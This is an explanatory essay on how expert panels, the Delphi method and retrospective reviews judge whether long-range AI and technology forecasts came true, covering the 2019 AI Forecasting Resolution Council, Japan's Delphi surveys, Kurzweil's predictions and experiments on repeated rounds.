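# Using expert panels to decide whether long-range AI forecasts came true

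## Why some AI forecasts need a panel to settle them

Some forecasting projects ask a panel of experts to decide whether a forecast came true, mostly when nobody measures the event or when people define it differently. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are of this kind. The decision about whether the event happened, or what value a quantity took, is the forecast's *resolution*. The written rule for what counts as the event having happened is the *resolution criterion*. A panel's decision is a *panel verdict*, and every panel verdict depends on a rule (majority, median, average) for combining the members' votes.

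Without a resolution, nobody can score a forecast or learn how good the forecaster was. Resolution is often easy. For a forecast that some AI model will score at least 90% on a named benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by 31 December, anyone can look up the published scores on 1 January. A forecast that AI progress will be rapid over the same period is harder to resolve. Two people who know every published score may still disagree, because one compares the period with the decade before and the other compares it with what the companies promised.

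Forecasting platforms try to stay with questions of the easy sort. Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, specifies its questions so that everyone understands, both beforehand and afterwards, which outcomes count. That takes a lot of work for AI, and it does not always succeed. Of 111 questions about AI progress that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, as Open Philanthropy (2023) reported. (Some of the others ran for more than six years and were not yet due, so the gap is not a failure rate.)

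Even a simple quantity can be measured in several ways. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of how much computing a dollar buys. Chips do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so the forecaster has to know which level counts. Some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two. The amount spent can also be unclear, since a start-up may raise a billion dollars from chip and cloud companies and pay the same billion back to them for hardware.

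A record can also settle a question in a way that fits its wording but not its ordinary meaning. One Metaculus contest asked about a Democratic majority in the US Senate, and the text required 51 seats. The Senate then split evenly, with the Democratic vice president breaking ties, which most people would informally call a majority. The administrators kept to the 51-seat requirement. Their rules called for a small panel only in contested cases, where the criterion had broken down, with at least three independent members who knew neither the organisers' hypotheses nor the participants' identities.

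### Four kinds of question

In 2019 the AI Forecasting Resolution Council began taking requests from forecasting projects to settle questions. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran it through their company Parallel Forecast, intended it for questions involving counterfactuals, comparisons across benchmarks, disputed terms or valuations.

The organisers' example of a counterfactual concerns the board game Othello. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster picks "superhuman Othello from self-play" as a marker of AI progress and predicts that it will be possible by 2020. The marker means a program that beats the best humans after learning only from games against itself. The organisers thought this forecaster had very plausibly been right, because the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess and Go, should work for Othello too. But they believed nobody had bothered to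 build a powerful Othello player, so on a strict reading the forecast failed.

Forecasts of whether the program will exist by 2020 can also hide disagreements about AI. The chance that it exists by then equals the chance that it is feasible multiplied by the chance that somebody builds it if it is. A person who puts these chances at 90% and 20% should answer 18%. So should a person who puts them at 30% and 60%, even though the two disagree sharply about AI.

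The organisers instead asked whether it would seem, with more than 95% confidence, that someone who tried could create the program with the AI technology of 2020 and some limit on resources. Experts have to judge this because no record can settle it if nobody tried. Somebody must also set the resource limit. An expert who is 90% sure has to vote no, so a panel of such experts would return the same verdict as a panel that thought the program was impossible.

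Researchers drop old tests and adopt new ones, so judging a forecast can require comparing results across benchmarks. For example, OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2. If researchers train later systems on a new version of Dota, somebody has to judge whether the new results are better than OpenAI Five's. Otherwise, a forecaster trying to predict the speed of progress ends up guessing which test researchers will favour.

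One disputed term is "hard-coded domain knowledge", which is knowledge of the task that programmers write in by hand. It is unclear how much of it a system can contain and still count as having learned from first principles. A larger example is *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy and published in December 2023, which includes questions about the fraction of labour that AI will automate. Answering them requires an estimate of how many fewer hours people would need, in the year of resolution, to produce what all the hours worked in 2023 were meant to produce, or a close substitute. By that standard, 1960s-style secretarial work might be 95% automated, since people now draft their own emails. Ordering screens in a fast-food restaurant count as a replacement for waiters even though the human touch is gone. The definition is careful, but *AI safety forecasting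 questions* still says that resolving a question might take a small research project.

Valuations differ from the other cases because the outcome being forecast is the evaluator's opinion. One of the organisers' examples asks how plausible a particular research programme on AI safety will seem to a given evaluator in three years. With Othello, there is presumably a fact about what the technology of 2020 could do, which the experts may get right or wrong. The organisers saw the danger of forecasting an opinion and set two conditions. Forecasters should generally find it easier to think about the underlying matter than about the evaluator, and the evaluation should track something important that is hard to define in any other way. It also takes judgement to decide whether a given evaluator meets the second condition.

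### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure for getting one answer from many experts is the *Delphi method*, in which a facilitator questions them anonymously in two or more rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, designed it in the 1950s for military forecasting. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave its purpose as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts an early trial, in which Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, though that estimate has never been tested.

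A 1964 RAND study that forecast technology decades ahead made the method widely known. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the research that followed and gave advice on each step. The procedure below includes its recommendations.

1. The facilitator chooses the panel. Rowe and Wright suggest five to 20 experts from different specialities. The evidence on numbers is thin: the two experiments they cite on panel size, with groups of between three and 11 people, found no clear differences in accuracy.
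2. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. In the classical version the first round is open, and the experts say which issues matter before the facilitator turns these into precise questions. Most later studies skip that and start with the precise questions.
3. The facilitator summarises the answers, usually as a median together with the *quartile range*, the span that holds the middle half of them. In the four-questionnaire version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, people whose answers fall outside that range defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright would collect reasons from everybody, since two people may give the same figure on quite different grounds.
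4. The experts see the summary and the reasons, and answer again. They can change their minds without losing face, because nobody knows what they said before.
5. The facilitator stops when the answers have settled down, which generally takes about three rounds. Settled answers can still differ. If the experts have good grounds for disagreeing, Rowe and Wright think it a mistake to hold further rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus.
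6. The facilitator combines the final answers with equal weight for each expert, as a mean or, where a few extreme answers would distort the mean, as a median.

Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions usually converged markedly from round to round. But agreement is not the same as accuracy, as the bomb estimates illustrate.

Delphi has since spread well beyond forecasting. Its most notable users now work in medicine, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). In AI, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a two-round Delphi to set a research agenda in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 32 experts. Fifteen took part, and 12 finished the second round, where they rated research questions and methods for importance and feasibility. The panel did not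 make or resolve forecasts, but one of the topics it ranked highest was how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved.

### The same procedure for a question about the past

A Delphi to resolve a forecast would look much the same from outside. Suppose 11 experts are settling the Othello question. The facilitator sends each of them the exact wording that the forecasters saw, along with a briefing on what self-play programs had achieved by the end of 2020 and on what hardware. In the first round, six vote yes and five vote no. One no voter writes that training would have exceeded the resource limit, while one yes voter cites the resources used to train a similar program for a harder game. The facilitator shares the vote count and the reasons with the panel, without names. In the second round, nine vote yes. The other two argue that nobody can be more than 95% sure about an experiment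 that never took place, and they don't change their votes in a third round. The verdict is yes, with a *vote share* (the percentage of members who chose that answer) of 82%.

The three experts who changed sides did so after learning a fact, but the other two disagreed about the wording, and no fact about Othello could have changed their minds. Panels that judge past events face both kinds of disagreement at once, and extra rounds seem much better suited to resolving the factual kind. If the last two experts had also switched, the panel would in effect have decided what the criterion meant, years after the forecasters had to make predictions based on it.

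The open first round also has to be dropped, because judges who rewrite the question are no longer resolving the forecast that people made. A panel resolving a yes-or-no question has to choose an answer even when it is split, whereas a forecasting panel can report a spread of dates. Under majority rule, six votes to five gives the same resolution as 11 to none. Khodyakov and colleagues describe the consensus of a Delphi panel as a form of evidence, which a decision-maker can weigh against other evidence. When a panel resolves a forecast, its answer becomes the outcome used to score every forecaster.

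Experts may be better at judging whether a forecast came true than at making one. Rowe and Wright cite a finding from research on expertise that expert opinion is more useful for assessing current levels than for predicting change. Many laboratory studies of Delphi have also used almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, where the panel estimates an answer that already exists. This is more like resolving a forecast than making one. But the subjects were often students who knew little about the topic, and Jupiter has a definite diameter, whereas whether progress was "rapid" depends on what people mean by the word.

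### What the council planned, and what came after

The organisers of the 2019 council planned to start with at least five members and possibly expand to 20 or more. Members were to come from a range of organisations and research fields and have a technical background in AI, with doctoral study as the minimum. They also had to understand that the letter and the spirit of a question can diverge. The council would meet once for each batch of questions, perhaps every quarter. For each batch, a member would spend an hour on a first look at the questions, two hours settling them and two to six hours on overhead, or about 20 to 36 hours a year if the council met quarterly. Members would pledge in public to answer as best they could, attend the meeting and vote, but they would not have to justify their votes. A simple majority would decide yes-or-no questions, and the council would not use Delphi.

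To protect the forecasters, the organisers required each project to enter its question on the council's request form exactly as the members would see it. The project's forecasters were to know that wording too. The organisers might add a briefing by the resolution date, but the wording alone determined what the members had to decide. Verdicts would go into a shared dictionary and inform later cases, somewhat as legal precedents do.

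It is unclear whether the council ever issued a verdict. The launch announcement called the project a beta version and pointed readers to a database of previous verdicts and upcoming requests, but no verdict seems to be on public record now. By late 2023, *AI safety forecasting questions* treated a resolution council as something a funder might still set up, which suggests that the first one had not become an established service.

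The later proposal, *AI safety forecasting questions*, would also have had a council estimate quantities that nobody publishes, whereas the 2019 organisers mostly described judgements about meaning. Several of its questions resolve to the council's "best estimate", for instance of the computing used in the largest training run by a given date, or of what the Chinese government will have spent on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China will probably not disclose that figure, according to the list, which leaves the judgement calls to the council. The list also notes that a council could give a number for the risk of extinction from one very large training run, but its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters, so resolving the question this way would rather defeat the purpose.

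### How to describe a panel

Readers learn little from the phrase "experts decided" because panels differ so much. The classical Delphi and the 2019 council differ on all five of the features that matter most.

| Feature | Classical Delphi, for forecasting | 2019 council, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Members do not know who gave which answer | Public membership, and members meet |
| Rounds | Two or more, until answers settle | One vote at a meeting |
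| Feedback | Summary of answers, with reasons | Briefing beforehand; no duty to give reasons |
| Voting rule | Mean or median, equal weights | Majority, for yes-or-no questions |
| Did the judges also make the forecasts? | The panel forecasts and does not judge | No, outside projects supplied the forecasts |

People who judge their own forecasts have a stake in the verdict, and even honest ones may interpret the criterion the same way they did when they made the forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in November 2025, uses this arrangement.

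How a project resolves its forecasts also affects what forecasters answer. First, one phrase may cover several events, so the answer can depend on the criterion used. Sempere reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work), and each could be met in a different year. Second, forecasters whose score depends on a panel have reason to offer a *metaprediction*, a forecast of what the panel will say, even when they expect the panel to be wrong. Third, a verdict may release money or set off precautions, which gives people a reason to prefer one answer and sometimes the means to bring it about.

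## Old technology forecasts judged by later panels

Several researchers have had experts or volunteers decide which technology forecasts from decades earlier came true. The share judged to have come true ranges from about 10% to about 70% across these studies, and much of that variation comes from how the judges counted. Many of the forecasts were made using the Delphi method, but the judges did not use it to assess them. In most of the studies, each judge rated a forecast once, or a committee agreed on a rating.

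### Eight judges and a hundred forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts judge the list. They came from a range of scientific fields in industry and universities, worked independently, and rated each forecast once. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives the scale:

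1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not Yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: simply wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts passed.

This rule can fail a forecast that nearly all the judges think came true. If seven judges rate a forecast "Okay" and the eighth rates it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If one of the seven had found it remarkable and rated it "Bingo", it would have passed. A median or a majority vote would have passed it in both cases. Muehlhauser, who did not have the individual ratings, guessed that another rule would have produced similar overall results. It could still have changed the verdict on particular forecasts.

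The judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, which was also among the four rated highest. Two forecasts of human hibernation, one for days and one for months, were among the four rated lowest. The judges split on vaguer forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". A lenient judge could count that one as true because of aerobics classes, while a strict judge who knew the same facts might want something that nobody in 1967 would have recognised.

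The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright asked whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. Some of the computing forecasts may also have been easy to satisfy, since "pervasive business use of computers" sets no threshold. The 80% figure is a weak guide to forecasts about AI, because the two computing forecasts among the four best rated concern the spread of computers and networks and don't depend on what programs would be able to do.

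### Japan's surveys and the word "partly"

Japan has produced a much larger collection of judged forecasts, because it has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Between 1,300 and 2,500 experts took part in each of the first five surveys. Over two rounds, they estimated when in the next 30 years each of several hundred "topics", such as an HIV vaccine, would become reality.

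Smaller groups of experts judged the forecasts. In 1996 the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the surveys since 1992, had subcommittees check the topics from the two oldest surveys (NISTEP, *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*, 1997). In 2009 twelve panels went through the topics of the first five surveys (Yokoo, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, 2011). Neither account mentions repeated rounds, individual votes or the amount of disagreement. Each topic has only a committee's verdict of realised, partly realised or not realised.

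The Institute for Future Engineering (IFENG) in Tokyo studied how many survey topics came true. Its study, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, compiles the verdicts reached about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| 1976 | 21% | 42% | 37% | 63% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
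| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The 1976 row uses NISTEP's counts of 114, 232 and 203 topics out of 549. IFENG's chart shows 63% of that survey's topics as partly realised and 16% as not realised. But 63% is NISTEP's figure for fully and partly realised topics together, so the chart probably contains a copying error.

The hit rate of the 1992 survey is therefore 10% on a strict count, which includes only fully realised forecasts, or 68% on a loose count, which adds those "partly realised". Between the 1971 and 1992 surveys, the hit rate fell by almost two thirds on the strict count but rose slightly on the loose one. IFENG points to a change in the topics. Short-term forecasts fell from 24% of the survey to less than 2%. Topics about how widely people would use a technology grew from 19% to 27%. These are hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, so judges often choose "partly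 realised".

Counting partly realised topics can even change the ranking of fields. In 1996, NISTEP's subcommittees assessed the 1971 topics and judged 34% of those in information technology to be fully realised, compared with 19% in health and medical care. With partly realised topics included, the figures were 65% for information technology and 82% for health.

The subcommittees had three grounds for calling a topic partly realised:

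- The topic had several parts, and at least one had come true while another had not.
- Part of a stated requirement had come true.
- The topic contained an expression with no number attached, which left its realisation open to interpretation.

Under this definition, a topic can gain credit because it is vaguely worded. Topics that bundle several developments together also do well. The 1971 survey had one on "external fertilization, ectogenesis, or artificial womb", which the experts had expected in 2001 or later. NISTEP lists it among the topics realised early because the first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, although nobody had built an artificial womb. The list of early successes from the 1976 survey includes technology for translating English documents, which was forecast for 1999. Translation programs existed by 1996, but the topic didn't specify how good the translations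 had to be.

The 2009 panels were at least as generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, all of which the panels had rated "partially realized". One is AI technology that mimics the brain's thought process, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another is a balance in the earth's heat budget, achieved through human effort, which they had expected in 2016. The earth was still warming, so the panel presumably gave credit for progress in renewable energy.

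These panels also did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because they often could not determine when a topic had come true. Something experts expected in 1980 that arrived in 2005 would count as a success. Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics in the five surveys came true at least partly, but this is weak evidence of whether experts can date a milestone.

It is hard to tell from the totals whether committees ever changed their verdict on a topic. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* reports that when NISTEP first checked the 1971 survey, about 20 years on, 64% of 530 topics had come true at least partly. In 1996 the share was again 64%, this time of 588 topics. The second pool was larger because more topics had fallen due. It also included topics forecast for later dates if they had already come true, which favours the forecasters, but leaving those out hardly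 changes the rate. Perhaps no topic changed status, or perhaps some were upgraded and others downgraded.

Yokoo adds that the share of fully realised topics grows with time, while about 30% stay unrealised. This suggests committees upgrade some topics from "partly" to "fully" realised. But the fully realised share fell from 28% to 26% between the first two checks of the 1971 survey, so either the larger pool of topics was harder to realise or the judges were stricter.

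IFENG (2023) describes a later reassessment in which researchers judged the topics of the 1997 and 2001 surveys, along with the 1992 topics that earlier judges had rated unrealised. The reassessment could only raise the 1992 survey's total of realised topics, because it did not recheck topics that earlier judges might have passed too easily. The procedure was more careful than the earlier one. After a first rating, the researchers searched public sources for evidence that a topic had come true. Where they found no objective evidence, they sent a questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts, and groups of experts then settled the final ratings in meetings. These stages were not Delphi rounds, because each had its own task.

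### The same predictions, marked by volunteers and by their author

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999. By his own counts, he was right on 102 of 108 predictions, or on 127 of 147. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) used nine volunteers, recruited mainly through the discussion site LessWrong and a Reddit forum on futurology. They rated statements from the book as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Each volunteer worked alone through a randomly ordered list, and there was no second round. They gave 531 ratings of 172 statements, or about three per statement. Of these ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false.

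A second group of volunteers, from a site called Youtopia, used almost the same instructions and was much harsher, rating 30% of statements true and 57% false. These volunteers chose which statements to rate, and most statements got a single rating, so some of the 12-point gap between the groups may come from which volunteers rated which statements. Both groups' results were far below Kurzweil's own figures of 94% and 86%.

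Kurzweil's leniency towards himself is the obvious explanation for the difference, but it may not be the only one, because he and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer described marking the first claim false and the second true. The passage is wrong if counted as one prediction but half right if counted as two, even though predicting conventional local roads required no foresight.

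People don't always judge their own forecasts favorably. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their predictions. The contributors had been too optimistic, and many had become disillusioned with the project. They perhaps had less to lose than Kurzweil, since a Delphi panel's forecast doesn't carry any one member's name.

Armstrong tried to control for hindsight in his instructions to the volunteers. He asked them to consider what a reader in 1999 would have taken a word like "routinely" to mean, and whether someone who believed the prediction then could have profited from it. He told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, but to accept anything that had come true by 2011, two years after the date in the book.

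The exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions had more judges. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* used volunteers, who were sent 105 statements in random order to rate on the same kind of five-point scale. Thirty-four returned ratings, and there was again no second round. About half of the ratings were "false", and about a quarter were on the true side.

The judges agreed moderately with one another. The standard deviation of the ratings for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean that everybody gave the same answer and 2 would mean that half said "true" and half said "false". Five statements, most of them about virtual reality or convincing simulated presence, received only "false" ratings. The judges disagreed most about whether computing had become so common that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

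The volunteers did this work in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had moved most meetings and classes online. Kurzweil had predicted remote meetings and remote teaching for 2019, and the volunteers were told to judge 2019 and ignore the current situation. If the date had been a few months later, wrong predictions could have become right, even though no long-run trend in technology had changed in that time.

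### Analysts in place of a panel

Open Philanthropy commissioned Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy that had already checked a large set of technology forecasts, to study how accurate long-range forecasts had been. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports that Bryce's analysts took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. For each forecast, an analyst searched for evidence of whether and when the event had occurred, in two independent sources if possible, and a senior analyst checked the work. They consulted outside experts only where sources conflicted or were missing, and no panel voted. They settled 435 of the forecasts and left out the rest for lack of time or information.

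The analysts counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave its own range of dates, they used that instead. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded (35%), including 12 of the 32 from *The Year 2000* (37.5%). The result for the book does not contradict the 45% from Albright's panel, because the analysts used a different selection of its forecasts and a stricter rule about dates.

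The analysts also recorded how much interpretation each verdict required. They needed none for 22% of the forecasts, a little for 37%, and a moderate amount or a lot for 41%, even though they had already excluded the vaguest statements. Using a search for evidence instead of a panel left these judgements to an analyst, who had to decide, for example, whether "automobile" includes trucks.

Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time in this study, compared with 48% for forecasts from quantitative trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND Delphi study, so the 16% mostly reflects that study, whose topics may have been unusually hard, rather than expert panels in general. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), whose approach Mullins followed, also found quantitative methods more accurate.

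A fixed rule about dates can produce verdicts that few people would accept. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by Muehlhauser, describes some from a study he had commissioned. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most readers would call close. But the analysts treated the forecast as a claim about when the share would first reach 55.2%, and they marked it wrong because that had happened in about 1985, just outside the permitted margin. They also marked wrong a correct description of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, because the stations had already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. A panel would probably have avoided both verdicts, though it might have reached others that nobody could reproduce.

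### What the hit rates leave out

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from old records how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead, but concluded that he could learn little from them. He found only a few systematic checks of large collections, including Albright's and Parente and Anderson-Parente's (2011) check of a Delphi's long-term accuracy, and judged that all of them had many of the same weaknesses. Parente had also run a Delphi on cognitive rehabilitation in 1987, in which 50 licensed professionals forecast 31 possible developments. Finley and Parente checked those forecasts after 30 years, using two methods of validation, in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (2019). A check like this at least covers a field narrow enough for the judges to know well.

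One weakness is the lack of a baseline. Forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting things that already seem likely. A 45% hit rate is excellent if informed people at the time would have got 20% of the items right, and poor if they would have got 60%. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 on Kahn and Wiener's list, so there is no way to know how they would have done.

The Japanese surveys allow a comparison between topics that many experts doubted and topics overall. In the 1971 survey, at least 30% of the experts said that each of 72 topics would never come true. By 1996, 81% of those topics were unrealised, compared with 36% of all the topics that the subcommittees assessed. Of the topics doubted this widely in the 1976 survey, 90% were unrealised. So the experts could tell more likely topics from less likely ones, though nobody knows how much better they were at this than other people.

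Most of the forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found to argue "a great likelihood" for each innovation on their list, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those estimates. This is ambiguous, but they also described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds run from 1 to 5 to 5 to 1, which correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the main list were all more likely than that, each needed a probability above 83%. On this reading, which Muehlhauser favours, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

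The Japanese experts gave a year for each topic but no probability. If they meant the year by which the topic was as likely as not to come true, about half the topics should have come true by their forecast dates. A rate close to 100% would then be a sign that the experts were too cautious. A figure such as 68%, which includes both partial and late successes, can't be compared with any particular target.

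Hindsight affects how judges read a forecast as well as how they rate it. One forecast in the 1964 RAND study said that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon. The analysts working with Mullins noticed that the bazooka had existed since 1942, and assumed they were misreading the forecast. Their assumption was reasonable, but it meant they were judging a forecast whose content they had partly supplied. The same study predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, this could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A judge who has watched the internet grow already has an outcome in mind when deciding which of these the forecast meant.

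None of these studies compared a panel's verdicts before and after its members had seen each other's reasons. Albright's judges and Kurzweil's volunteers rated alone, and the published Japanese results contain only the committees' decisions. It is therefore unknown how many disagreements arose because a judge lacked a fact that a second round might have supplied.

Muehlhauser describes one way to handle a vague forecast. The forecaster writes it down with the reasoning behind it and examples of what would and would not count, and names the people who will decide whether it came true. Metaculus did something similar for a question on whether either of two groups would produce, by the end of 2018, fairly convincing evidence that its "low-energy nuclear reaction" technology worked. "Fairly convincing" meant a credence above 50%. Two named judges, Huw Price and Carl Shulman, were to settle the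 question, and if they disagreed, a majority of three named physicists would decide. All forecasters then have the same judges and deadline, but they have to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics. Over several decades, they must also allow for the chance that a judge will be unwilling or unable to answer.

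## Experiments on what repeated rounds do to a panel

Anonymous rounds with feedback usually make a panel's answers slightly more accurate and bring them much closer together. Most of the evidence comes from students answering almanac questions, and some comes from short-range forecasts that researchers checked a few months later. No experiment seems to have tested repeated rounds on a panel deciding whether an old forecast had come true.

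### The RAND experiments

In 1968 RAND tested the Delphi method, which its own researchers had invented. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes groups of 11 to 30 students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students knew enough to estimate the answers but did not know them. Each student answered alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again.

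The group median moved closer to the true answer on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse.

Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the test with real forecasts. They divided 151 UCLA students into eight groups and had them predict demographic, economic and political figures up to about six months ahead. Each group answered 20 of the 40 questions, and the researchers later found the true answers to 32 of the 40. Of the 128 group medians for those 32 questions, 45 improved, 14 got worse and 69 stayed the same. Of the medians that changed, 76% improved, so the method did at least as well on these forecasts as on almanac questions.

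The improvements were small, however. The table converts the average errors that Dalkey and Brown report into ratios. An error of 2.8 means the group's median was typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.8.

| Questions | What the group saw between rounds | Error in round one | Error in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 almanac questions, 1968 | Median and quartiles | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 32 forecasts, 1969 | Median and quartiles | 2.7 | 2.6 |
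| 80 almanac questions, 1969 | Median and quartiles | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| The same 80 questions, other groups | Median, quartiles and a relevant fact | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The answers converged much more than they improved, which Dalkey and Brown called "overconvergence". For each forecast, they divided the group's error by the spread of its answers. This ratio rose on 29 of the 32 questions, by a median factor of 1.8. Since the errors had barely fallen, the spread must have shrunk by nearly half on a typical question.

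In the first round, agreement was a fairly good sign of accuracy. Groups whose answers were more spread out also tended to be further off, with a correlation between spread and error of 0.39 for almanac questions and 0.63 for forecasts. After feedback, answers are close together partly because people have seen the median. A panel that publishes only its final round therefore leaves out the first-round spread, which is the more informative measure of disagreement.

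### Delphi against averages and meetings

Averaging a panel's first-round answers takes only one questionnaire, so later rounds are worth running only if they improve on that average. Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi beat simple averaging, two in which it did worse and two with no real difference. Accuracy improved significantly over the rounds in only five of the 12, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was too small to be significant or appeared only under some conditions.

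Two of those conditions seem relevant to resolving forecasts. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on almanac questions from their own field, and less accurate on questions from outside it. A 1984 study by Parenté and colleagues found that extra rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. A resolution panel mostly answers "whether" questions too, but about past events rather than future ones.

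Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. In a 1982 experiment by Boje and Murnighan, panels became less accurate over successive rounds on three of four items.

Some of the benefit may come from considering the same question a second time. A few studies included control groups that answered the questions again without seeing anyone else's answers. According to Rowe and Wright, these comparisons suggest that feedback added nothing or even did harm. They point out that most of the groups with feedback saw only means or medians, without any arguments. That is a reasonable defence of the full method, but many real panels also circulate little more than a median.

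The evidence against face-to-face meetings is weaker than Delphi's reputation suggests. In one RAND experiment, two groups of five graduate students each answered ten almanac questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, 23 students answered questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

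Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. The teams then met to discuss four or five of the indices. Discussion made most of the Delphi teams' answers worse but improved most of the other teams' answers. Dalkey concluded that discussion degrades estimates more often than not, but a safer conclusion from these experiments is that discussion did not reliably help people who had already exchanged their estimates.

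By Rowe and Wright's count, Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, and counted three studies in which Delphi did better, one in which it did worse, and two ties. They then ran a larger experiment, in which they assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods, and gave each group ten almanac questions with percentages as answers. One question was what share of the US population was aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900.

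The two-round Delphi groups had the lowest average error, at 5.6 percentage points. Nominal groups, whose members answer alone, talk, and answer alone again, had an average error of 5.9 points. Prediction markets, where participants traded contracts that paid out according to the right answer, had an average error of 7.1 points, and ordinary meetings 7.2. The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but Delphi was the only method that did significantly better than averaging the estimates its members had made beforehand.

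These meetings probably went better than meetings of experts would. The students had no hierarchy, so they had little reason to defer to one another, and Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse where one exists. A council of AI researchers would include people who depend on one another for jobs, funding or reviews, which is a better argument for anonymity than any of these accuracy figures.

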